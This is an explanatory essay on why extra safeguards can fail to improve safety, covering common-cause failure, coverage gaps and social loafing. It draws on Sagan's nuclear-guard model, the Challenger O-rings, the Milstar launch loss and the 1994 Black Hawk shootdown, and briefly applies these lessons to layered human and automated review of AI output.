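# Why adding safeguards can lower safety: redundancy and the diffusion of responsibility

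## Why would anyone expect more safeguards to mean less safety?

In safety engineering, redundancy means having more than one safeguard that can do the same job, so that if one misses a fault, another has a good chance of catching it. This is why airliners carry spare engines and organisations have a second inspector check what the first has already checked. Some researchers argue that redundancy can reduce safety, particularly when the safeguards are people who know about each other.

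On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. A single AWACS, a radar and command aircraft, was controlling both flights. Its crew knew the helicopters were in the area, but none of them warned the fighter pilots. When investigators asked who should have been tracking unidentified aircraft there, two groups within the crew each named the other.

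Such cases suggest that adding a controller can reduce the chance that at least one controller will act. A controller here is a person, organisation or machine that observes a process and can act to keep it safe. The claim conflicts with simple arithmetic that much of safety engineering relies on, and that arithmetic is correct within its limits.

### The arithmetic of a second check

A safeguard is any check, barrier or reviewer that should stop a fault from becoming a loss. Suppose an inspector has a catch rate of 90 per cent, so she misses one fault in ten. If a second inspector is just as good and his misses are independent of hers, he misses a tenth of the faults she missed, so together they miss one in a hundred. A third inspector, equally good and independent, reduces that to one in a thousand.

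The mathematician John von Neumann applied this reasoning to computers in 1956, when they ran on thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer, which made the system more reliable than any single machine. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that this method also let engineers demonstrate levels of reliability too high to test directly. US aviation regulators want safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and no laboratory can run a test that long. But if tests show that each of two units has a 1 in 10,000 probability of failing over some period, engineers can multiply the probabilities to get 1 in 100 million for the pair without further testing.

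Extra safeguards make a system more reliable when they are arranged in parallel, so that only one has to work. In a series arrangement every part must work, so each addition lowers reliability. In a worked example from Auburn University, four units that are each 95 per cent reliable give a system reliability of 99.999375 per cent in parallel and about 81 per cent in series.

Organisations usually mix series and parallel arrangements, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Several people on the AWACS could have warned the F-15s, which looks parallel, but each warning depended on a series of steps: somebody had to keep the helicopters on the radar picture, connect them with the contact the fighters were reporting, and get the message to the pilots in time. An arrangement can also be parallel for one kind of error and series for another. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two separate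 protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. Both must fail for the plant to miss a necessary shutdown, but only one has to misfire to cause a needless one. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that such a design makes failures to act less likely and may make unwanted actions more likely.

### Where the multiplication breaks down

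The weak point is the phrase "nothing to do with hers", which assumes independence. Independence can fail in at least three ways, with quite different effects on safety.

One reason is common-cause failure (sometimes called "common-mode"), in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash, which clogged them all. A 747 can fly on one engine, and the industry had treated the loss of all four as practically impossible. The crew restarted the engines at a lower altitude and landed safely. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost in 1996 after its guidance computer received a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which failed in the same way a few milliseconds later.

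Engineers try to get around this by building the backup differently. That helps, but less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some situations are harder to handle than others, so if one channel has failed, the situation is more likely to have been a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands will therefore generally fail together more often than once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby think people have drawn too gloomy a conclusion from this. Experiments and models point to considerable benefits from a second, different channel, though nobody can say in advance how large they will be in a given system.

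A coverage gap is a task that nobody does because each party believes another is doing it. The AWACS case is a fairly pure example. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents* that the surveillance section said it covered the area south of the 36th parallel, while the other controllers tracked everything to the north, where the no-fly zone lay. The other controllers said that surveillance tracked unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations assigned surveillance to track unknown aircraft throughout the zone.

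Leveson and colleagues describe errors of this kind as flaws in a process model, a controller's picture of the thing it controls. That picture has to include what the other controllers are doing, and here both sides had it wrong. The term comes from Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, which treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of broken components. STAMP suits this case well because nearly all the equipment worked.

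However, the shootdown is weaker evidence than it may look. The crew were talking under threat of court martial, so they had a personal stake in their accounts of who was responsible for what. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative arm of the US Congress, records that one official familiar with the inquiries counted more than 130 separate mistakes. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff correctly wrote that "not just one, but a series of safeguards" had been in place and had failed, but it doesn't follow that a smaller crew with fewer safeguards would have done better.

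The third way is social loafing, in which people know a shared task is theirs but put less effort into it than they would if they were doing it alone. A related idea from social psychology is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when others could act too. The AWACS carried a "shadow" crew of experienced staff to watch over the new crew on its first flight. During the accident, one of them was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to the rest area to read and nap. It is unclear from the record whether they relaxed because a full crew was already at the consoles or would have done so anyway.

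In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant and, as one of their tasks, verify an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Half were solely responsible for this task. The other half knew that a partner was doing the same checks in parallel and that only the pair's joint result would count. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 out of 144 decisions, while people with a partner fully checked 85. The researchers suggest a fairly reasonable motive for checking less: one diligent person is enough to check the automation properly, so someone with a partner may feel less need to be diligent.

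Coverage gaps and social loafing are both cases of behavioural coupling, in which one safeguard works better or worse because another exists. Common-cause failure can happen without this coupling. For example, the ash cloud that stopped four engines would also have stopped a single engine.

### Why shared blind spots alone cannot make things worse

People who distrust redundancy often run these problems together, as if showing that two checks are not independent were enough to show that the second is harmful. It isn't, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Write *q* for the share of faults that the first checker misses, and *c* for the share of those misses that the second checker misses as well. The share that gets past both is

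*q* × *c*

and since *c* is a proportion it cannot exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed *q*. If the two checkers are independent, *c* is simply the second one's ordinary miss rate. If they share blind spots, *c* is higher. At the limit they have exactly the same blind spots, *c* equals 1, and the second check achieves nothing. Documentation from the engineering software company PTC states this limiting case directly: in PTC's *Product Rule*, two redundant items that always fail together are as reliable as one item. So a correlated second check may waste money, but the faults that get through are no more numerous than before.

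Adding a safeguard lowers the total catch rate only if the first checker gets worse, so that *q* rises, or if the addition introduces a new hazard. Some invented figures illustrate the first case.

| Arrangement | First checker misses | Share of those the second also misses | Faults that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | no second checker | 10% |
| Two, independent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
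| Two, with some shared blind spots | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Two, with identical blind spots | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Two, independent, both much less careful | 35% | 35% | 12% |
| Two, some shared blind spots, both less careful | 20% | 60% | 12% |

Only the last two rows are worse than a single checker, and in both the first checker catches less than before. If two equally good checkers miss things independently, they do worse than the original checker alone only when each misses more than about 32 per cent (the square root of 10 per cent), so their individual catch rates must fall from 90 per cent to below 68. With shared blind spots, a smaller fall is enough. If the two always miss the same things, any fall makes the pair worse than the lone checker. Correlation and loafing are therefore more dangerous together than the usual separate listing would suggest.

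The Berlin experiment gives an idea of where real people might fall. Each partner checked about 59 per cent of the decisions, against 78 per cent for those working alone. At least one partner checked 125 of the 144 decisions, or 87 per cent. If both had kept up the solo rate and chosen their checks independently, they would have covered around 95 per cent, so loafing seems to have removed about half of the expected gain. Cymek and colleagues say it cancelled the whole gain, because the difference between 125 and the solo figure of 112 was not statistically significant. That reading is too strong for a study with 36 participants. The data are compatible with either no benefit or a decent one from the second person, and they give no sign of a loss.

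Confidence in one safeguard can also weaken another without anyone slacking. Before the 1982 incident, the industry was so sure the 747's four engines would not all fail that it taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple failure as faulty instruments, which made them less able to recognise a real one. Something similar may have happened in the F-15s. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Iraqi, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The accident board concluded that the leader reasonably took this as confirmation, but the wingman maintained that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. If the board was right, the leader fired with more confidence than he would have had alone, because he relied on a check that had not taken place. GAO also reports that a later investigating officer thought the leader had probably announced the attack before the wingman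 replied, in which case the reply made no difference.

### When the addition is itself the hazard

A safeguard can also cause harm without changing anyone's behaviour. In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan suffered a partial meltdown after a piece of zirconium broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Designers had added the zirconium as an extra safety feature (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

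Downer has an example that allows the trade-off to be calculated. Imagine an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Extra engines make it less likely that all of them will fail, but every engine is also one more thing that may explode. With *n* engines, the chance of disaster is

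1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

where 0.99ⁿ is the chance that no engine explodes and 0.09ⁿ is the chance that all of them fail without exploding. One engine gives 10 per cent, two give 2.8, three give 3.0 and four give 3.9. The second engine is a great improvement and the third is already a mistake. The probabilities are absurd for a real aircraft, as Downer says himself, but Boeing has used the same argument, with realistic figures, to defend giving its 777 two engines.

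Checkers can also create hazards of this sort. A reviewer might wrongly halt a process, and a reviewer who needs access to a dangerous material or a secret is another person who might misuse it.

### Where the question came from

The argument combines ideas from separate fields. Reliability engineers were multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts by the 1950s, and in the following decades they worked out how common causes of failure undermine that calculation. Social psychologists began studying why bystanders fail to help after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, and loafing on shared tasks became a subject of its own in the 1970s. Organisation theorists then asked what happens when the redundant parts are people and departments. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory, which holds that complex, tightly coupled systems will have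 accidents whatever anyone adds to them. A rival group studied "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are said to run hazardous operations with very few accidents, partly through redundancy. The political scientist Scott Sagan combined the engineering and the psychology in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), on guards at nuclear sites. He criticised the habit of assuming that more redundancy means more safety, more than any particular device. His criticism is relevant to defence in depth, the principle of placing several different safeguards between a hazard and harm.

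AI developers now use both automated monitors and human reviewers to check a model's output, and outside evaluators and regulators may examine the same system afterwards. Both problems could arise here. Two copies of one model, reading the same text, may share nearly all their blind spots, so the second could add very little, but by the algebra above, that alone does no harm. A human reviewer who knows that software has already screened the output may read it less closely, and an evaluator may skip a test because they believe the developer has run it. By weakening the other checks, these changes could leave the whole arrangement worse than a single careful reviewer.

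## What did Sagan argue about adding guards?

Hardly anyone questioned adding guards at nuclear sites when Sagan wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed more security forces to its nuclear sites, and experts told Congress that the sites needed still more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* calls it "undeniable" that doubling a plant's guard force would make sabotage harder. Sagan, who had already studied accidents with nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*, pointed out that leaders also have a political reason to favor adding guards. After a disaster, the public wants to see them act, even if nobody is sure what went wrong.

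Sagan described three ways in which extra guards could make a site less secure. A new guard might be working for the attackers, which he treated as a "common-mode error". The guards might all become less vigilant because they have colleagues ("social shirking"). Managers who feel well protected might take bigger risks ("overcompensation").

Sagan warned against assuming that more guards must mean more security. He didn't show that guard forces should stay small, nor did he recommend it. The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn (2004) stressed this in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply published alongside Sagan's paper.

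### A guard on the wrong side

Sagan's worry here was narrower than common-cause failure in general. He had in mind additions that bring the common cause with them. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, separates failures that one component induces in another from failures with a shared outside cause, and a treacherous guard belongs with Downer's exploding engine. (Yellman also thought that Sagan had made too much of redundancy's pitfalls.)

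Each recruit raises the chance that the force contains a traitor. If one recruit in a hundred would help an attacker, a force of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one traitor, and a force of fifty has about a 40 per cent chance.

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, give the example of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. In 1984 she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, and officials posted extra security staff at her residence after a series of death threats. Some officials wanted to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she thought it would discredit her claim to be secular. On 31 October two Sikh guards assassinated her. One was newly added. The other was a long-standing bodyguard and her personal favourite, so the danger was probably there before the extra guards came, but adding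 them may have given him an accomplice.

Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. This shows that guards can themselves be a threat, but we would need to know what share of the employees were guards to tell whether they are more dishonest than other employees.

In his 2004 reply, Bunn argued that having more guards can also help against a traitor. If five guards are fighting three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four. With twenty guards, it becomes nineteen against four. A larger force also has enough people to require two at every critical task, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Bunn's argument seems right for a gun battle, but it is less reassuring about a guard who quietly passes on the patrol schedule or stands next to the person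 he means to kill.

### The shirking calculation

Sagan's term "social shirking" covers both social loafing and diffusion of responsibility. He thought the technical literature had neglected it because redundancy theory came from work on machines. Guards know that there are other guards, but an engineer's redundant units are usually, as Sagan puts it in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, "inanimate objects, unaware of each other's existence".

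His model starts from the usual arithmetic of independent, parallel safeguards. If each of *n* guards has a probability *p* of stopping an attack, the force as a whole succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every guard fails. Sagan then let *p* depend on *n*. A lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone, so

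*p* = 0.75 − 0.15(*n* − 1)

With two guards, each is 60 per cent effective. Both fail 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair is 84 per cent effective. With three, each is only 45 per cent effective, and their combined effectiveness falls to 83 per cent. The table gives the rest, next to three alternatives that Bunn proposed.

| Guards | Sagan: each addition subtracts 15 points | Bunn: each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Bunn: each addition multiplies by 0.95 | Bunn: guards start at 10% and improve in numbers |
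|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Even on Sagan's assumptions, adding a second guard improves security. It would reduce security only if it lowered each guard's effectiveness by more than 25 percentage points. Adding a third guard makes security slightly worse, but if each addition lowered effectiveness by 14 points instead of 15, three guards would be slightly better than two. Each guard's effectiveness falls to zero at six guards because the model subtracts a fixed amount for every guard added, and a seventh would make it negative.

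Bunn's main objection was that nobody had public data on how strong these effects are at any size of force. If each added guard multiplies individual effectiveness by 0.85, the force's total effectiveness peaks near 92 per cent at five guards, then declines slowly to about 85 per cent at ten. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 per cent and stays there until the force is very large.

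Bunn considered multiplication more plausible than subtraction because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and the people running them evidently don't believe that individual effectiveness falls to zero after a handful of guards. This is a fair point against a collapse at six guards, but it is weak evidence about milder losses, because Sagan was questioning those people's beliefs.

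Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* presents the invented figures of 75 and 15 per cent as research findings about how often witnesses to a crime call the police. Bunn treats them as assumptions, and the guard calculation does not test them. The calculation also does not explain why guards would slacken, a question game theorists have since studied in models such as *Redundancy and Reliability*.

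### When guards do better in numbers

Bunn's last column is based on a different idea, that having colleagues may make a guard more effective. Guards at some US nuclear plants had told the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that terrorists would hopelessly outgun them. They said they would probably run and expected their colleagues to do the same. Having more guards with better weapons might persuade them that they could win. The column therefore starts with one guard who is 10 per cent effective. Each added guard multiplies individual effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten guards, after which individual effectiveness declines. With nine guards, total effectiveness is almost 100 per cent, though each guard is only 43 per cent effective.

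Bunn also added to Sagan's case. A site that expands its guard force in a hurry may make its existing guards work longer hours, which leaves them tired and resentful. It may also cut short background checks and training, or hold down pay to cover the cost. Bunn cited some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that all of this was happening at some US plants after regulators ordered tighter security. A slower, better-funded expansion could avoid much of this damage, but it would do less to prevent shirking, because the guards would still have colleagues to rely on.

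A more basic problem with the formula is that it treats every guard as able to stop the attack alone. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, judged redundancy in Sagan's sense to be "of little relevance" to nuclear security. According to a later paper by Navid Ghaffarzadegan, he doubted that a single guard could necessarily perform the whole function, in which case another guard isn't a spare.

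If stopping an attack takes two effective guards and Sagan's 15-point loss still applies, one guard has no chance, two succeed 36 per cent of the time, three 43 per cent and four 35 per cent. The best number of guards rises from two to three, and adding the second guard matters far more than when one effective guard is enough. Against a larger attack, the best number might be higher still.

Bunn also pointed out that a guard force's effectiveness depends on the attack it faces. A force that reliably beats three attackers may have no chance against ten, so extra guards may add little protection against a small attack and a lot against a big one. US regulators therefore specify a "design basis threat", the number and capabilities of attackers that a site must be able to defeat. They raised it for nuclear power plants in April 2003. The details are classified, but Bunn wrote that the new threat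 was reportedly far smaller than the four teams of four or five that attacked on 11 September.

### Could exercises settle it?

Real attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to supply data, so Bunn proposed using exercises. US nuclear facilities already stage mock attacks with equipment like that used in laser tag. Analysts could compare how forces of different sizes perform and add the results to the computer models that help sites decide how many guards they need. One widely used model drew on records of past small-unit battles. In it, larger forces did better, but nobody had designed it to detect changes in how effective each guard was. Bunn wanted independent teams to design the exercises because guard forces were unlikely to consider that they might shirk.

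Defenders know when an exercise is happening. Bunn acknowledged this and said that analysts would have to allow for effects, such as shirking, that the artificial conditions suppress. This seems to me a serious limitation. Exercises could test whether larger forces fight better, but they would be much less useful for finding out whether a guard on an uneventful night shift looks at his monitor less often because three colleagues have monitors too.

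Without such data, the design researcher Don Norman went further than Sagan did. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), he endorsed Sagan's paper and applied it to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspected that the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers, and concluded that fewer would have a better chance of catching problems. He may be right, but the crash is equally consistent with none of the reviewers having had a good view of the switches.

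### Overcompensation and the Challenger O-rings

Overcompensation happens when people use added safety to do something more dangerous. Unlike in shirking, the safeguards may work as well as before. One of Sagan's examples is the child-resistant aspirin bottle, which he says led to more child poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away in the medicine cabinet.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, if the primary ring failed to seal, pressure was meant to push the secondary into the gap behind it. But the weather was exceptionally cold, which makes the rings less resilient, and both failed.

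The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned about the cold. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a postponement. According to Sagan, all four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the secondary ring. One manager later recalled asking what would happen if the engineers were right to worry about the primary ring, and "the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat".

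Sagan contrasted this with two better-known explanations. The commission's report emphasised production pressure, saying that officials stretched the rules to get the shuttle launched. Sagan replied that officials had discussed the cold that night, following the existing rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept abnormal risks as normal, and that its managers were following procedure. Sagan thought this didn't explain why they didn't ask for more time, or at least wait for the afternoon, when the weather was expected to improve. He argued that they went ahead because they trusted the backup.

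They had reason not to, because six months earlier the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly (1985), in *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, had warned the company's vice president of engineering that a secondary ring in a nozzle joint had eroded while the primary never sealed. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, the kind that later failed on Challenger, the outcome would be "a jump ball".

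The managers' change of mind is good evidence that the second ring influenced the decision, although it comes partly from people explaining themselves after a disaster. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, since pressure to launch would have given managers a motive to look for reassurance, which the second ring supplied. Redundancy did harm overall only if the managers would probably have postponed the launch with a single ring, which is plausible but can't be checked.

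The second ring also had a physical drawback. The commission found that Thiokol had lengthened part of the joint to make room for it, and that the longer part bent more easily under pressure than the equivalent part on the Titan rocket, which had a single ring.

### Simulating the three problems

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated all three mechanisms on a computer in *How a System Backfires*. In the simulation, managers notice a gap in security after a delay and hire guards to close it. If some guards were treacherous, security could fall again before it reached the target. Shirking alone made the system inefficient, and it worsened the damage from treachery. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire.

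These results depend heavily on the assumptions, which an earlier conference version sets out in full. In that version, Ghaffarzadegan models two sites that together need ten guards and start with eight. Every guard is fully effective until there are more than ten. With twelve guards, effectiveness falls to 0.7, so they do the work of only 8.4. With twenty or more, effectiveness stays at 0.55. Managers who keep hiring therefore eventually reach their target, with a little over 17 guards doing the work of ten. Ghaffarzadegan notes that this pattern holds as long as effectiveness doesn't approach zero. The simulation doesn't refute Sagan, because effectiveness does reach zero in his calculation, and even in the simulation there is a range where adding guards makes things worse.

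The treachery result is just as sensitive. The model assumes that managers can supervise at most ten guards. With ten guards, each has a 0.05 per cent chance of being an infiltrator, but with twelve the chance rises to 1 per cent. After a delay, the expected 0.12 infiltrators among twelve guards would also more than double the attackers' power. Given these assumptions, it is not surprising that adding guards backfires in the model.

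Overcompensation works more slowly. Managers who feel secure open new sites or run existing ones harder, which requires more guards. When security falls, they cut back, which softens the damage from infiltrators. But over a longer period they keep expanding until the guard force is stretched. Even initially weak attackers then become a threat, so starting with weaker attackers only delayed the backfire.

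Ghaffarzadegan then let supervision grow with the guard force, and security reached its target with all three mechanisms switched on. In the model, infiltration depends on how far the number of guards exceeds the capacity to supervise them, so this remedy was almost bound to work. For a real site, the useful question is whether the people who vet and supervise guards can keep up with the hiring.

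## How can every group believe that another group is checking?

Sagan's shirking guard does less because he knows that his colleagues are on duty. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes a failure that can happen even when everyone is working hard, because their process models of one another are wrong. An inspector who wrongly thinks that a colleague has already run a test may reasonably skip it.

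Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, explains that a controller's process model can be wrong from the start or become wrong when something changes and nobody tells the controller. She borrows the ergonomist Jacques Leplat's idea that accidents are most likely where two controllers run neighbouring processes or act on the same one. Leplat described an iron and steel plant where the signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working and stayed broken, because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it.

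Leplat also cited a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of the incidents that damaged equipment happened where different groups' work overlapped, although such areas were a small part of the total. The overlap may have contributed to these incidents, but the work in those areas may also have been more dangerous to begin with.

Sometimes one person's wrong assumption about another is enough to cause a failure. As an Airbus A320 approached Bangalore, the pilot correctly carried out his half of a procedure by switching off his flight director, which displays steering guidance, and assumed that the copilot would switch off his as well. With both off, the autothrottle would have controlled the airspeed. Because the copilot's stayed on, the aircraft entered a different descent mode when the crew selected a lower altitude, which contributed to a crash short of the runway.

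### The Milstar loss

On 30 April 1999 a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage took off from Cape Canaveral carrying a Milstar military communications satellite. The satellite had cost about $800 million and the launcher another $433 million. The satellite was meant to orbit at an altitude of 22,300 miles but ended up between 549 and 3,347 miles, where it was useless. An engineer had typed one number in the Centaur's software as −0.1992476 when it should have been −1.992476.

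The number belonged to a filter on the Centaur's roll rate readings, meant to stop the Centaur from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite. With the wrong value, the filter reduced the readings to roughly zero, so the flight control software could not detect the roll and sent the wrong commands. The Centaur began to tumble, and its small thrusters used up their propellant firing to steady it.

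Leveson traces the number back to December 1997, when control dynamics engineers at Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the main contractor, sent the company's flight software group a memo with the correct values and the location of an electronic copy. By February 1999, when a software engineer was merging more than 700 constants from different sources to make the flight tape, the electronic file was gone. He started from another file that needed only five changes, typed them in by hand, and entered one exponent as 0 instead of 1.

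His supervisor did not check the typing. A control dynamics engineer compared a printout with the memo by eye, but the numbers were in different formats, and he missed the error. Quality assurance staff then confirmed that the sign-off report had all the right signatures.

After that, no simulation used the number that would be used in flight. Honeywell had written and tested the software containing the filter, but didn't have the flight tape. Lockheed Martin's simulation laboratory used a file built from the original, correct values. Analex, which was responsible for independent verification, split the work between two offices. Its Cleveland office checked the autopilot's design using a report that gave the correct number, and its Denver office tested the software with default values.

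The Denver office checked only that the constants on the tape fell within a permitted range and had not been altered by a change of format. The wrong number passed both checks. In a NASA presentation, *High Technology Systems with Low Technology Failures*, Craig (2010) calls it "in specification but out of family", meaning that it was within the limits but unlike the values engineers would expect. He adds that analysis of the prelaunch data could have caught it.

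A guidance engineer at the launch site nearly caught the error. On Friday 23 April she noticed that the roll readings had changed significantly with the new constants. She left a voicemail for the head of control dynamics in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday until Monday, when the engineer would be working the second shift. The head of control dynamics and the engineer who had specified the filter values listened to her message and rang the supervisor. He couldn't find her email and promised to call back. By the time he called back, the engineer who had specified the values had left the room.

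The other two agreed, correctly, that the readings had changed because the tape had, but they thought the change was intended. Nobody in Denver spoke to the woman who had raised the concern or asked for a printout of her data.

On launch day another engineer saw that the roll readings were too low, since a rocket standing on its pad should register the earth's rotation. The engineer ran a program to test the gyroscopes, but that program used default constants too, and it reported that the gyroscopes were working correctly.

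The table sets out the mistaken beliefs and missing knowledge that Leveson describes in her two accounts of the loss.

| Who | What they believed or did not know | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Control dynamics engineer who signed off the constants | Did not know that anyone had retyped them, or that no later test would use them | A colleague had typed five by hand, and the tests used other values |
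| Flight software staff | Did not know that the independent tests left out the flight values | Analex's Denver office used defaults |
| Lockheed Martin's simulation laboratory | Believed that it could not run the flight values | It could, and doing so would have exposed the error |
| Analex, Denver | Believed that its simulation could not test the filter properly, and did not know that Cleveland was checking only the design | The simulation would have exposed the error, and neither office tested the loaded value |
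| Military contract monitors | Did not know that the values were typed by hand, or that neither Lockheed Martin's simulations nor Analex's Cleveland office had tested them | They had approved a verification plan with a hole in it |

The accident board could not find a single "process owner", someone responsible for understanding the whole software process and making sure people followed it properly. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, found similar confusion about roles in other losses of the late 1990s, including the Mars Climate Orbiter, and called it "diffusion of responsibility and authority". Social psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that each person feels less responsible, but Leveson is describing how organisations divide up work. An engineer can feel fully responsible for her own part while nobody is responsible for another part.

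*Engineering a Safer World* summarizes the failure by saying that nobody tested the tape and everyone thought someone else was doing it. The details support a slightly weaker claim. Several groups didn't know that the others had left the tape out, but it is not clear that they had ever thought about it. The two groups best placed to run the test skipped it because they mistakenly thought their equipment couldn't do it, and they could have made that mistake even if they had been the only checkers on the project.

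### Too much redundancy, or too little?

Before the tape reached the launch site, the only protection against the mistyped constant in the Milstar launch was one engineer comparing two lists by eye. The launch had plenty of redundancy on paper, but the simulations used other numbers and would have missed the error every time.

By the earlier algebra, a test that misses everything adds nothing but does no harm on its own. To blame the number of checks, one would have to show that they led somebody to do less. Leveson thinks they did, and writes that redundancy can cause complacency and overconfidence, "as in this case". Her evidence is thin. She suggests that launch managers may have set up no software checks at the site because they trusted the earlier testing, but she calls this speculation. The Air Force program office had cut its support for monitoring the software by more than half since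 1994, but it said it did so because the software was mature and had caused no trouble, not because others were watching.

It is also hard to see how removing groups would have helped. Without Analex, Lockheed Martin's laboratory still would not have known that it could run the flight values, because that knowledge had been lost in a series of corporate mergers. One more working test would have saved the satellite, so the fault was too little redundancy, and the number of organisations involved made that difficult to see. A smaller project might have noticed the missing test sooner because fewer people would have had to compare notes, but that advantage comes from communication, which a large project can also manage.

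Leveson's own advice fits this reading. She says that anyone relying on redundancy must analyse in detail what each check covers and where the gaps are, but she doesn't tell engineers to remove checks.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Karen Marais and Nicolas Dulac also rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways of designing for safety, and say it is better to remove hazards. Milstar gives some support to this view. The satellite's manufacturer had asked for the filter, then decided it was unnecessary and told Lockheed Martin. Lockheed Martin kept it for "consistency", though removing it would have eliminated the constant that was mistyped.

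### How the belief survives

At the steel plant, anyone could see that the signal was still broken, so each department could tell that the other had not fixed it. The two departments may have disagreed about whose job it was, or each may have been waiting for the other to give in. A missing test is much harder to notice, because to people not involved in the testing it looks the same as a test that found nothing.

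In the 1994 shootdown over Iraq, people repeatedly took silence as a sign that a colleague was doing the job. The Black Hawk pilots radioed their route to the AWACS using code names for places, and believed that its crew was following them. The controller who received the message later testified that he had no idea which towns "Whiskey" and "Lima" were. After the shootdown, he looked for the card that listed the codes and found it in another section of the aircraft.

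The operation's commander had good reasons to believe the system worked. He had flown on the helicopters dozens of times, had heard their crews report their positions, and had seen no sign that the AWACS crew was ignoring them. He also flew F-16s, and because he saw the helicopters' flight times at F-16 briefings, he assumed that every squadron received them. But the F-16 squadrons had asked for the times and went to collect them themselves, because their pilots often flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15 planners, whose pilots rarely flew that low, had not asked for them.

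An officer on the AWACS was responsible for making sure the fighters followed the rules of engagement. He heard the lead F-15 pilot report an unknown contact but did not step in, because he expected the pilots to consult him before firing. He testified that he thought the call "engaged" meant the pilots were going down for a closer look.

The two fighter pilots may have relied on each other in the same way. The leader said he took the wingman's call of "Tally two" as confirmation, but the wingman told investigators that he had not identified the helicopters as either friendly or hostile. He had expected to see Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew, because the leader had called them Hinds, and he saw nothing to contradict that. If both men were telling the truth, only the leader had identified the helicopters.

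The leader's identification was poor. He described three glances of less than 1.25 seconds each, and when test pilots flew the same kind of pass, they could not recognise the Black Hawks or see the American flags on them. But he had made an identification before he asked for help, so it would go too far to say that each pilot left it to the other. The wingman's account is also in doubt, because six months later, at a hearing on whether he should face a court-martial, he testified that he could identify the helicopters as Hinds.

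### Telling a coverage gap from reduced effort

Work records are a good place to start looking for a coverage gap. In the Berlin experiment, people with a partner checked the automation less often, but they still checked it. A coverage gap should look more like Milstar, where no simulation used the flight constant. Even a complete absence of checks is not conclusive, because people can also completely neglect a task they know is theirs.

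It therefore matters what each group believed, and the best time to ask is before anything has gone wrong. Answers given after an accident are much less reliable, as they were from the AWACS crew, who had a court-martial to fear. If an organisation asks each group separately who tests the flight tape, and each names another group, it has found a gap. The same question would not have revealed the problem with the Berlin participants, who knew exactly what their partners were supposed to do and did less anyway.

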